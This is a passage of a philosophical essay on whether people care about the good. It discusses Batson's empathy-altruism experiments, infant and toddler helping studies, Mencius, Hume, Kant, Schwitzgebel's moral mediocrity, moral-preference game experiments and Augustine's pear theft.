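Sober and Wilson also argue that evolution probably gave us an ultimate concern for others. A mother who ultimately cares about her own feelings will help a crying child only if she notices that it is in trouble, feels bad about it, and believes that helping will make her feel better. A mother who just wants the child to be well can skip the last two steps, so fewer things can go wrong. Stich objects that selection could have made the self-interested mother just as reliable by giving her an unreflective belief, which experience could not change, that helping will make her feel better. If he is right, either kind of parent could have evolved, and we have to look at how people behave to find out which kind we are.

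### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson, of the University of Kansas, has spent some four decades studying why people help. He gives them another way to get the selfish benefit, as Suzie's father did with her, and sees whether they go on helping.

Like Aquinas and Adam Smith, Batson thinks that we come to care about others through compassion. He calls this emotion empathy, and defines it as feeling sympathetic, warm, softhearted or tender towards someone in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset, alarmed or anxious at the sight of someone suffering. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an ultimate desire to relieve the other person's need. He doesn't claim that empathy always leads people to help, since they may want other things more, or that people never help without it.

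Psychologists can induce empathy in experiments. In a 1969 study, Ezra Stotland told some people to imagine how a patient felt during what they believed was a painful medical procedure, and others to watch the patient's movements. Those who imagined the patient's feelings reported more empathy and showed stronger physical arousal. Dennis Krebs found that people were more aroused by the pain of someone similar to themselves, and more willing to make a sacrifice to help that person. An egoist can accept these findings and say that empathy is unpleasant and people help to get rid of it, which is how Hobbes explained giving sixpence to a beggar.

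Batson and colleagues tested this explanation in 1981. Each student watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. It was actually a recording, and Elaine was working for the experimenters. After two trials, Elaine told Martha, the assistant giving the shocks, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. Martha suggested that the student watching might like to take Elaine's place.

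The experimenters varied empathy by giving each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very like or very unlike the student's own. They varied how easily the student could escape by telling some students that they could go if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused.

If empathic people help only to end their own discomfort, they should help when the alternative is watching Elaine suffer eight more times, but leave when they can. If they want Elaine to stop suffering, leaving would not achieve that, so they should help either way. When empathy is low, defenders of egoism and of altruism expect the same result, since both think that people who feel only distress will leave if it is easy. The two sides therefore disagree about only one of the four groups, the people with high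 empathy who can easily leave.

| Empathy for Elaine | Escape | If people help to relieve their own distress | If empathy produces altruism | Share who took her place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Low | Difficult | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High | Easy | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High | Difficult | Many help | Many help | 82% |

Of the eleven students who felt close to Elaine and could have walked out, ten (91 per cent) took her shocks instead. The groups were small, but on the egoist's account this one should have behaved like the eleven students who felt little empathy and could leave, of whom two helped.

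Batson's group ran six experiments of this kind, with different people in need and different ways of making escape easy. Five showed the same pattern. In the other, which was designed to break the pattern, the group told students that the shocks they would receive in the other person's place were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because a person can want someone else's relief for its own sake and want to avoid pain more. Still, the prospect of moderate, harmless pain was enough to stop most of the helping.

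An egoist can object that leaving the room doesn't end the distress, just as you would go on thinking about your mother if you left her in terrible trouble. Perhaps the students who felt close to Elaine expected to keep thinking about her, and those who didn't feel close expected to forget her. The first group would then help for their own peace of mind, even when they were free to leave. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they would be able to put the victim out of their minds. Empathic people helped even when they expected to stop thinking about her easily. This is strong evidence against the idea that they help to escape an unpleasant feeling, at least in situations like these.

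### Guilt, praise and good moods

Helpers may also want benefits other than relief from distress. For example, people may have learned that others expect more of them when they feel for someone, so they may help to avoid blame. In 1986 Batson's group gave students notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. They told some students to read objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt, then invited all of them to spend time with her. Half believed that Janet and the experimenter would both know if they refused. The others returned their answers in sealed envelopes to a professor who had supposedly never seen the notes, and they read that Janet would never learn of the invitation if they declined. The students who had imagined her feelings offered more help than the others in both conditions, even when they believed that neither Janet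 nor the experimenter would know if they refused.

People can feel guilty about refusing to help even if no one else knows, so Batson's group next gave them an excuse to refuse. They asked students to pledge time to a young woman in need, on a form that showed how seven other students had answered. On some forms five had agreed, and on others only two had. Students who felt little empathy were less likely to help when most others had refused, while those who felt a lot were likely to help whichever form they saw.

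In another study, students could work on one task to win raffle tickets for a $30 prize, or on another to spare a fellow student electric shocks. The experimenters told some of them that one task used numbers and the other letters, and that most people preferred whichever kind earned the tickets. This gave those students an excuse to choose the tickets, because they could tell themselves they just liked that kind of task better. The excuse did not reduce helping among students who felt empathy.

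In one of these studies, students could offer to take another person's shocks, but they had to pass a test first. The experimenters told some students that most people passed and others that most failed. Someone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer for the hard test and then not try, or "take a dive", as Batson and Shaw put it. Students with little empathy did worse when they believed the test was hard, but students with a lot of empathy did better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were looking for a way out.

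The next possibility is that people help in order to feel good about having helped. Batson's group led students to expect that they could spare someone a series of shocks, with no harm to themselves. The researchers then told some students that they wouldn't get to help, and told some that the shocks had been called off by luck. Students who wanted to feel like rescuers should have been disappointed when luck spared the victim. But those who felt empathy were as pleased when the threat had gone away by itself as when they had removed it. Their mood improved least when the victim was still going to get the shocks and they couldn't prevent it. Butler had likewise observed that people can be glad when a third person does the good they wished for.

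In a related study, students felt either much or little empathy for a young woman who had lost her parents in a car accident and was trying to keep her younger brother and sister from being put up for adoption. While they decided whether to help her, they named the colours in which words appeared. People are slower to name the colour of a word that relates to what is on their minds. Among students who felt empathy, those who helped were slower on words such as NEEDY and ADOPT, but not on words such as PROUD, PRAISE, GUILT or SHAME. I put less weight on this result than on the others, since a person may want praise without having the word in mind.

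Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed a subtler selfish reward. Perhaps empathic people look forward to sharing the victim's relief, whoever brings it about. The mood study can't exclude this, because a student who wanted to share the victim's happiness would also be pleased if the relief came by luck. Smith's group compared helpers who expected to hear how things turned out with helpers who did not. Empathic people in both groups helped more, but a check on the experiment's set-up had failed, so the researchers turned to a different analysis, which favoured their own theory. Batson's group then let people choose between hearing again from a person in need and hearing from someone new, after experts had put the chance that the person's situation would improve at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. People seeking shared joy should choose a second interview more often as the odds improve. Those who felt empathy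 were more interested in hearing from the person again, but there was no sign that better odds increased their interest.

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, thought that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, they should help less when they expect something else to cheer them up. Mark Schaller and Cialdini led some people to expect a pleasant experience whether or not they helped, and reported in 1988 that the results supported the theory, though they admitted that the evidence was weak. Batson's group ran two studies with a similar design and found that empathic people still helped when they expected a pleasant experience anyway. Batson and Shaw concluded that the theory was probably wrong but allowed that "we may be the ones who are wrong".

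### Feeling at one with the victim

A different objection applies to all of these experiments. Perhaps when we feel empathy, we stop distinguishing clearly between ourselves and the other person, so the student who helps Elaine is in some sense helping herself. Melvin Lerner wrote in 1980 that when we feel compassion, we are reacting to the thought of ourselves in the victim's place. Batson agrees that if the distinction between self and other vanished, so would the distinction between egoism and altruism.

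Cialdini and his colleagues tried to measure this merging in 1997. They showed people seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person in need. They also asked how far people would use the word "we" to describe that relationship. They reported that in three studies this feeling of oneness led people to help, and empathy had no separate effect.

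Their measures don't show the kind of sameness the objection needs, which is being one and the same person rather than being alike, as two copies of a book are. If Sophia saves money at 30 for her old age, she isn't being generous, because she is the woman who will spend it at 70. Choosing two heavily overlapping circles may mean that I feel close to someone or think we have a lot in common, but it doesn't mean that I take myself to be her. Joshua May remarks that a person who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional, and few people who stop to help a stranger are delusional.

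Cialdini's results still count against Batson if closeness leads people to help and empathy only accompanies it. Batson and colleagues criticised the method of the three studies, ran two experiments that avoided the flaws they had found, and reported that empathy again led people to help.

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from small samples, and Batson's group did much of the work. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many well-known findings from that period. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues retested part of Batson's work with 680 people online, using an analysis plan registered in advance. They found clear support for the link between empathy and helping, so the link is unlikely to be a fluke. The evidence about why empathic people help still rests mainly on the older, smaller studies.

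### Toddlers and infants

If adults have learned to help because it benefits them, very young children should be less inclined to help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds help adults without being asked or rewarded. When an experimenter dropped a clothespin, for example, they crossed the room to pick it up. They helped even when they had to leave a new toy or get past obstacles, and even when no parent was in the room. In a later study by the same researchers, rewards seemed to make toddlers less willing to help, which would be strange if they had been helping to get rewards.

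These studies control for fewer selfish motives than Batson's do. Parents may well have smiled at these children for helping at home, and the children may have wanted another smile. But children seem to start managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only later. Warneken and colleagues also found some spontaneous helping in chimpanzees, so the tendency may be older than our species. Batson (2009) granted that much helping by children and other primates probably doesn't come from empathy. He wrote that it may not be altruistic, or may come from a source of altruism he had not studied.

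Other psychologists looked for a preference for good behaviour even earlier in life. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that infants prefer those who help. In their experiment, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down. The experimenters then offered each infant both characters and noted which one it reached for. Fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve of the six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took the study as a sign that we are born with a moral sense.

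Later attempts to repeat it had mixed results, so thirty-seven laboratories on five continents ran a joint study, ManyBabies 4, and reported it in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants and analysed the choices of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of the infants who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. To test whether infants just like things that go up, the others were shown characters pushing a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85 per cent chose the one who pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half.

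If nearly all infants preferred helpers in this set-up, as the 2007 results suggested, several hundred of them would not have split evenly. The new study does not rule out a weak preference, or one that appears later. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, slightly older infants did look longer at helpers, in a scene with a ball instead of a hill. The paper suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. In another series of experiments, *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants who had seen one character help another expected it to help again, but only if the same character needed the help. They seemed to be working out who cared about whom, which is not the same as approving of kindness in general.

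Even the original result would have been weak evidence against egoism, because an infant who reaches for the helper may want a useful friend. The replication therefore doesn't make egoism more likely, but it removes what had seemed the most striking evidence that people prefer good to evil before anyone teaches them to. The toddlers who pick up clothespins are now better evidence of an early inclination to help, although they are old enough to have learned it.

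### What remains of egoism

Egoists still have some explanations that nobody has ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sealed envelope wouldn't keep a choice secret from God. Many people believe that a supernatural being knows what they do and will punish or reward them for it, in this life or the next. If they also believe that God is particularly angry with those who feel compassion and do nothing, self-interest would lead them to help in every experiment in which Batson's empathic students helped. One could test this by comparing believers with people who expect no such judgment. If empathic atheists helped too, egoists would need another explanation for them.

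An egoist could also combine the explanations, since a student who leaves Elaine's room no longer has to see her but may still feel guilty, and a student with a good excuse may still be distressed. Batson argued in 2011 that no known selfish explanation, or combination of them, accounts for all the results. I think he is probably right, because egoists need a more complicated combination with each new experiment, and simplicity was their main advantage. Batson and Shaw add that once we accept altruism in a few cases, we no longer have a reason to assume self-interest in the many cases that either motive could explain. Someone who sits up all night with a friend after a breakup, for example, may be altruistic, self-interested or both.

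Evidence against egoism doesn't establish altruism, because people might help in order to uphold a principle such as fairness. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that anyone wants to uphold a principle for its own sake, and none that rules it out. Chandra Sripada and Stich have proposed that people have ultimate desires to comply with the norms of their culture, many of which have nothing to do with morality. A student might then help Elaine because helping is the norm. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that some helping involves no ultimate desire at all, because people repeat what earned rewards in the past or what served their ancestors. Batson didn't design any of his experiments to separate these possibilities from altruism. The distinction matters less than it seems to for whether people prefer good to evil, since someone committed to fairness for its own sake also prefers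 the better outcome. Someone who follows norms prefers it only where the norms are good.

As a last defence, an egoist can ask where our altruistic desires come from. Suppose a boy's parents praise him whenever he is kind to his sister, and by the age of ten he wants her to be happy for her own sake. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think this desire has a "taint" of egoism. Learning through reward is a very old mechanism, which even sea slugs have, and it evolved because it benefits the learner. Piccinini and Schulz call the boy's desire non-classical altruism. They reserve "classical altruism" for desires for another's welfare that have no such source, like an inborn concern for members of one's group or an accidental soft spot for stray cats.

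They also give that name to a desire for someone's welfare that we have only because it serves our own, which would make Hobbes an altruist of a kind for giving his sixpence. That seems too generous to Hobbes, who would no longer have wanted the beggar's relief if he had found an easier way to stop feeling bad. The boy may have learned to care about his sister because he was praised for it, but if the praise stops, he goes on wanting her to be happy, at least for a time. Unlike Suzie, who looked for another companion once she had her tickets, he doesn't look for praise elsewhere.

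On the usual definition, then, the boy is an altruist, because egoism is a claim about what people ultimately want, not how they came to want it. But if people learn to care through reward, whom they care about may depend on which kindnesses the adults around them noticed. A child whom everyone praises for looking after his sister may never learn to care what happens to a stranger.

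## The view that people care about the good but rank it below other things

The shopper may have felt sorry for the stranger and kept his $30 anyway. Many philosophers think ordinary wrongdoing is like this. People care about others or about doing right, and not only as a means to something else, but they care more about money, comfort or their own families. This view is much older than the experiments on altruism, and it doesn't require people to be either egoists or saints.

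### Mencius and Xunzi

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, asks us to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He says anyone would feel alarm and pity, and that these feelings wouldn't come from a wish to win favour with the parents, earn praise from neighbours or escape the sound of the child's cries. Batson later tested selfish motives much like these in experiments. Mencius doesn't say that everyone would run to the well. He calls the alarm a sprout that can grow into benevolence, and thinks human nature contains three others, which can grow into righteousness, propriety and wisdom. He says people need to cultivate these sprouts even to look after their parents, and that doing so can enable them to care for the whole world.

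Mencius tells King Xuan of Qi that he has a sprout of compassion. The king had seen a frightened ox on its way to the sacrifice and ordered his men to take a sheep instead. His subjects thought him stingy, but Mencius believes the king acted from compassion, because he had seen the ox and not the sheep. Mencius asks why a king whose kindness reaches an ox does so little for his people. He says the king is able to help them but doesn't.

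In another passage, Mencius says that a starving beggar will refuse food if the giver tramples on it first. Yet a man will accept an enormous salary without asking whether it is right to take it, because he wants a fine house and grateful acquaintances. Mencius thinks such a man once had the beggar's sense of priorities and has lost it.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the following century, replied that human nature is bad and that goodness comes from deliberate effort. People want profit and feel envy from birth, and following these feelings leads them to fight. A hungry man who lets his elders eat first has learned to act against his inclinations. Xunzi compares human nature to crooked timber that a carpenter has to steam and press straight. This raises the question of how the first teachers became good. Xunzi answers that the sages worked out rituals and moral standards through long thought and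 practice, just as a potter makes pots out of clay although pots are not part of the potter's nature.

Both philosophers think that anyone can become good but that it takes years of training, so they expect much the same of adults. They disagree about whether children care about others before any training. The toddlers who picked up clothespins are slight evidence for Mencius, though they were old enough to have learned to help.

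### Hume's confined generosity

David Hume thought that people are generous by nature, but mostly to those close to them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he writes that few people love any other single person more than themselves, but that nearly everyone's kind feelings, taken together, outweigh their selfish ones. He points out that most heads of households spend most of their fortunes on their wives and children. The weights from the dictator game show how both claims can be true. Suppose a father values a dollar for each of his four children at 0.3 of a dollar for himself. He won't give up a dollar so that one child gets one, but he will if all four get one, since four times 0.3 is 1.2.

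Hume calls this "confin'd generosity" and thinks it almost as harmful to a large society as selfishness, because a man who takes things for his children also conflicts with other families. His remedy is rules about property rather than more kindness, and people adopt these rules because everyone gains from them. He adds that our untrained moral opinions are partial in the same way, so if the shopper spent the $30 on her children's dinner, she and her neighbours might hardly think it wrong.

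People still care somewhat about strangers. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume asks whether anyone out walking would tread as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. He thinks that when our own interests aren't involved, we have at least a "cool preference" for what is useful to humanity over what is harmful, even if it is too weak to make us act. Someone could therefore have this preference all her life and never help a stranger.

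### Kant on self-love

Immanuel Kant gives a precise version of this view in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He thinks that every human being, even the worst, is moved by both the moral law and the desire for happiness, which he calls self-love. Good and bad people therefore have the same motives but rank them differently. Good people pursue their happiness only as long as duty allows it, while bad people do their duty only as long as it doesn't conflict with their happiness. Kant thinks that we all tend to put happiness first. He calls this tendency radical evil, from the Latin word for root, and it covers ordinary cheating as well as atrocities.

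Kant distinguishes three grades of it. Frail people sincerely accept the right principle but fail to follow it, as the shopper would if she judged that she ought to call out but didn't. Impure people do what is right but need some further incentive, as she would if she called out partly because another customer was watching. Depraved people put their own interest first as a matter of principle, though they may still behave well. A grocer who is honest because it brings in customers may behave perfectly all his life, but Kant would still call his heart corrupt.

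This makes the theory hard to test, and Kant admits that we can't observe the principles people act on, sometimes not even our own. For evidence that the tendency is universal, he relies on a catalogue of human vices, including the secret insincerity of close friends and the hatred people feel for those they owe a favour. He also cites a member of the English Parliament who said that every man has his price. Kant says that if everyone would give in to some temptation, we are all evil by his definition. The politician's remark does suggest an experiment, in which someone offers an honest person larger and larger bribes until they give in.

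Kant denies that a human being could want evil for its own sake. He argues that our natural desires can't be the source of evil, because we didn't choose them and a creature with nothing else would be just an animal. Nor can our reason have rejected the moral law altogether, because then defying the law would itself be a motive, and a being with that motive would be a devil. Human wrongdoers still recognise the law but make exceptions for themselves. A thief, for example, wants other people to respect his property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil*, Kant thought a diabolical will was either incoherent or at least impossible for human beings. He assumes that nobody can stop feeling the authority of morality. A psychopath with no interest in morality would seem to be a counterexample, even if he had no wish to defy it.

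### Aiming to be average

Kant judges people by an absolute standard, but Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, suggests that most of us aim to be about as good as our peers. In one of the experiments he cites, Robert Cialdini and colleagues put up signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing about a ton of fossil wood a month. When a sign asked people not to remove wood, 1.7 per cent of them took some, compared with 8 per cent when it said that many past visitors had done so.

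Schwitzgebel also cites studies in which people seem to treat a good deed as credit that lets them behave worse later. For instance, participants who had chosen products from a mostly "green" online shop gave less in a dictator game afterwards and lied more for money. He offers the idea only as a conjecture because none of this evidence is decisive. Even with the worst sign, 92 per cent of visitors took nothing, and they may have been following a fixed rule against theft. The studies of moral credit mostly found small effects, and journals may have published only the positive results.

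This view would explain some odd findings about professional ethicists. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review 18 comparisons between ethics professors and other academics. They used public records to count how often professors voted, listened for slamming doors at philosophy conferences, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates.

| Conduct | Ethicists or ethics sessions | Other philosophers or sessions |
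|---|---|---|
| Let the door shut noisily during a talk | 18% | 24% |
| Left cups behind after a session | 17% | 18% |
| Did not pay the conference fee | 26% | 24% |
| Did not reply to a student's email | 38% | 41% |
| Had not spoken to their mother for over a month | 10% | 11% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% |
| Reported giving less than 3% of income to charity | 34% | 58% |

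When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled all the observations, they counted 20.8 per cent of the ethicists' acts as falling short, against 21.1 per cent for other philosophers. Ethics books were also more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. The one large difference in the ethicists' favour, on charity, is based on the professors' self-reports. Half the questionnaires came with a promise to give $10 to charity for each reply. The promise raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59 to 67 per cent but made no difference among ethicists.

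The answers about meat are the most telling. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. Yet the ethicists were about as likely as the other philosophers to have eaten mammal meat at their last dinner. Schwitzgebel imagines an ethics professor, Max, who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong, defends the conclusion in class, and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. Everyone around him is eating meat too, and he now thinks less of them all, himself included, but he has not changed what he eats.

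Other explanations are possible. Ethicists may spend their time on questions too abstract to affect their daily lives, or ethics may attract people who need arguments to behave as well as others do by habit. Schwitzgebel and Rust also chose measures that were easy to count, so they didn't measure things like how gently ethicists speak to their children.

The obvious objection to the conjecture is that most people believe they are more honest and fair than average, so if they were aiming for the middle, they could relax. An eminent ethicist once told Schwitzgebel that he was aiming for a B+, but denied holding that view when Schwitzgebel asked to quote him by name. Schwitzgebel replies to the objection that we should look at how people adjust their efforts. A student who says she is aiming for a B+ but doesn't work any harder after getting a C+ was only hoping for a B+.

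Another difficulty with this reply is that if we read people's aims off their conduct, most people will turn out to aim for the middle simply because most people are near it. The conjecture is substantive only if it implies that people change when their peers do, and in the studies he cites most of them didn't. A weaker claim is still plausible. He makes it while dismissing the excuse that we can't all be saints. Most of us could be more generous and more reliable with little sacrifice, he writes, but "We simply prefer not to do these things."

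### Doing what one thinks right

So far, caring about the good has mostly meant caring what happens to others. Some economists now think that people also want to do what they believe is right, regardless of how the money is divided. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews the evidence for this moral preference hypothesis. Some comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Responders accept a split of 8 to 2 more often when the proposer's only alternative was 10 to 0 than when it was 5 to 5. The responder chooses between the same payoffs in both cases, so concern for how much money others get can't explain the difference.

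The dictator can again take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Suppose she thinks the even split is right, and doing what she thinks right is worth *m* dollars to her. If *w* is the weight she puts on the stranger's money, she shares when 5 + 5*w* + *m* exceeds 6 + *w*, or when 4*w* + *m* is greater than 1. Even if *w* is zero, she will share if *m* is more than a dollar. An experimenter can separate the two motives by changing which option she thinks is right while keeping the payoffs the same. Any change in her choice should then come from *m*.

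Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, used a trade-off game. The chooser could give 13 cents to each of three people, herself included, or take 15 cents and give the other two 23 and 13. The instructions described either the equal option or the one with the larger total as the way "to be nice". In one study, 49 per cent chose the equal option when it was described as nice, and 9 per cent chose it when the other option was.

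Each participant also played a dictator game with 10 cents. When the equal option was labelled "nice", participants who chose it gave away 40 per cent of their money and the rest gave 19 per cent. When the option with the larger total was labelled "nice", participants who chose it gave 30 per cent and the rest gave 17 per cent. Generous participants therefore tended to choose whichever option the experimenters called nice. If they had cared only about equality, or only about the total, they would have favoured the same option under both labels.

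The same series included a test of whether people were just copying others. Some participants read that four of five earlier players had chosen equality, and others read that four of five had chosen the larger total. This information changed the share choosing equality by at most 12 percentage points, while the label changed it by 37 or more. The result counts somewhat against Schwitzgebel's conjecture, although five strangers online may not count as peers.

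Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, found two flaws in the design. First, the larger total also paid the chooser two cents more, so selfish people would choose it and then give little as dictators, which could produce part of the pattern. Second, the "nice" option was always the one that changed the starting amounts, so people who like to act would favour it. In the corrected version, the chooser got 13 cents either way, nobody had a starting amount, and only one option was labelled, with a phrase such as "be generous" or "be unfair". Among 784 participants, 69 per cent chose the larger total when the wording favoured it and 40 per cent when the wording favoured equality. People who followed the wording again gave more as dictators, but the gap had shrunk to about a cent or less out of ten. Labelling an option as bad was no more effective than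 labelling one as good.

The repaired experiment shows that wording matters, and how much. Assuming nobody deliberately went against the label, about 29 people in 100 followed it and the other 71 would have chosen the same option regardless. Even those who chose against the label gave away roughly a quarter of their money. So people seem to want to do the right thing and also to care how others fare.

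Critics might say that participants were only obeying the experimenter. Capraro and Rand accept that they were hinting at what was appropriate, and say that this was the point. But if a hint can change what people think is right, their desire to do right will lead them to good outcomes only when the hints are good.

### Where the effect disappears

Wanting to do right seems to matter less in the ultimatum game. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, first asked people what the right offer was, and 92 per cent said half. He then had 575 people play both the ultimatum game and the trade-off game. If proposers were generous because they thought it right, those who chose the option labelled "nice" in the trade-off game should have offered more than those who did not. When "nice" meant equal, they offered 46 per cent and the others 48. When it meant the larger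 total, they offered 44 per cent and the others 50. Capraro concluded that proposers offer a lot because they dislike inequality and, to a lesser extent, because they fear rejection. But he used the original trade-off game, which gave the chooser an extra two cents, so some of those who seemed to follow the label may have been selfish.

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing while the proposer keeps his share and never learns of the rejection. In one of their two experiments, they asked half of the participants to choose what they thought was morally right. This raised the average offer in the impunity game from 4.3 to 4.9 cents out of ten. In the ultimatum game, the average offer rose only from 4.8 to 4.95 cents, which could be due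 to chance.

A proposer who fears rejection already has a selfish reason to be fair, so an appeal to morality adds little. This fits both the view that people rank morality below their own interest and the view that they rank it above, because morality and self-interest favor the same offer. Only the impunity game distinguishes the two views, and there people gave up money to do what they thought right.

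In the impunity game, responders whom the experimenters had asked to do right set a higher minimum acceptable offer, 4.2 cents instead of 3.4, although rejecting an offer in that game costs the responder money and does not affect the proposer. They may have felt that accepting a stingy offer was wrong or humiliating. Whatever their reason, a higher minimum could only reduce the total that the two players received.

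Studies of moral wording have had mixed results. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, report that some experiments found dictators more generous when they had to take money from the other person instead of giving it, while others found no difference. FORRT's *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2026 to reproduce a 2016 study of moral frames in a bribery game. The trade-off result seems more reliable, since Tappin and Capraro registered their plan in advance and found it again, but the participants chose between sums of a few cents.

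### Can the view explain too much?

This view can easily fit any behavior. If the shopper returns the money, we can say she cared enough about the stranger, and if she keeps it, we can say she cared more about something else. Unless we say in advance how much she cares, the explanation adds nothing to a description of what she did.

Taken literally, though, the claim that people rank the good below self-interest is false, since many players in dictator games give money away. Defenders should therefore say that people give the good less weight, rather than always putting self-interest first. That version predicts that the same person will do right when it takes little sacrifice and stop as the sacrifice grows. Batson's students who felt for the victim behaved this way when they left rather than take the strongest shocks. The weights would explain nothing if the size of the sacrifice didn't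 affect people's conduct, or if people did wrong just as often when doing right took no sacrifice.

The hardest cases for this view are choices in which helping someone costs nothing. Suppose a player in a dictator game gets $5 whatever she does, and can let a stranger have either $5 or $1. Hume's cool preference is enough to make her choose $5, and Kant would expect the same, since self-love gives her no reason to refuse. If she understands the choice, doesn't think the stranger deserves less, and still picks $1, it is hard to say that she cares about him but cares about something else more.

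## The view that some people want evil for its own sake

In his *Confessions*, the Christian theologian Augustine of Hippo describes a theft that brought him nothing. Late one night in his sixteenth year, he and some friends robbed a neighbour's pear tree. The pears neither looked nor tasted good, and his parents had better ones. The boys barely tried the fruit and threw a huge load of it to the pigs. Schmid's *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* quotes his confession that he had "no temptation to ill, but the ill itself".

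Augustine finds this hard to believe. When we ask why someone committed a crime, he says, we expect to hear what the criminal hoped to get or feared to lose. A murderer may have wanted his victim's wife or property, or revenge, but nobody would believe that he killed for the sake of killing. So Augustine looks for another motive for his theft. He wonders whether he was imitating God's unlimited freedom by doing something forbidden and getting away with it. He also remembers that he would never have stolen the pears alone, and that among his friends he was "ashamed of not being shameless".

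Aquinas concluded that Augustine hadn't wanted the theft for its own sake, but had stolen the pears to behave like his friends, try something new or break a rule. According to Schmid, nearly all later readers have agreed with Aquinas. But a boy who wants to answer to nobody shouldn't care so much what his friends think. Scott MacDonald suggests that Augustine stole only because he had both motives. Schmid objects that nobody can be independent and follow the crowd at once. Yet teenagers often defy adults to impress one another. It is harder to explain why stealing bad pears would impress anyone. If the boys admired the theft because it was wrong, Augustine's wish for their approval explains why he joined in, but not why they admired wrongdoing.

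### Three claims about wanting evil

Augustine suspects that he wanted to steal because stealing was wrong. This is stranger than the common case of wanting something that happens to be wrong. A persecutor who tortures heretics to save their souls wants something evil but thinks it is good. Glen Newey, reviewing books on evil in the London Review of Books in 2010, observes that we don't treat such errors as ordinary mistakes. Hitler presumably had his own idea of the good, but we don't say that he meant well.

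People also seem to want things they know are evil. The shopper does this if she admits to herself that keeping the $30 is wrong. The philosopher Lars Svendsen, whose book Newey reviews, calls evil "instrumental" when people knowingly do it for some further goal, and "demonic" when they do it just because it is evil.

Augustine's theft, as he first describes it, is demonic in Svendsen's sense. *Perverse Reasons* (2021) defines the motive more exactly. A person acts for a "normatively perverse" reason when she does something because she thinks it is wrong, or bad for her, although that thought, if true, counts against doing it. Newey points out that an act must already be evil for anyone to do it because it is evil. Someone who dances naked round a cemetery, wrongly believing that this is wicked, is only being silly. But the dancer still has the motive, and the dispute is about whether anyone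 can have it.

Defenders of the guise of the good can accept that people want what is evil, often knowingly, as long as those people also see something good in it. They can even accept that an act's wrongness is part of its appeal, if breaking a rule makes the person feel free. But they must deny that anyone wants something just because it is evil and sees nothing good in it. Tenenbaum must deny this of every desire, while Raz applies the thesis only to intentions and so must deny it only of what people set out to do.

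In a later paper, *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) distinguishes taking an act's badness as a reason to do it from being moved by the features that make it bad. A torturer who delights in his victim's pain is moved by the very thing that makes torture evil, but he may never think of it as evil. Defenders of the guise of the good can say that the pain looks good to him, so their view is compatible with sadism. Psychological egoism is incompatible with sadism if the torturer wants the pain for its own sake and not just for the pleasure it gives him. He clearly prefers a morally worse outcome, whatever he thinks about good and evil. The argument about Augustine concerns the narrower question of whether anyone could be against goodness itself, which Kant thought impossible for human beings.

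### Despair, spite and self-hatred

Michael Stocker argued in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that people are sometimes attracted to what they see as bad. Yao (2017), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, explains that his case rests largely on realistic descriptions of such people. In a foul or desperate mood, a man may want to destroy something precious to himself or to others, and look for whatever strikes him as a bad thing to do. Spite and self-hatred can have the same effect. Someone who hates himself may turn down a job because he would love it. On this view, if we mostly want what we think good, that is because of our upbringing and how we have trained ourselves, and we can also want something without thinking it good.

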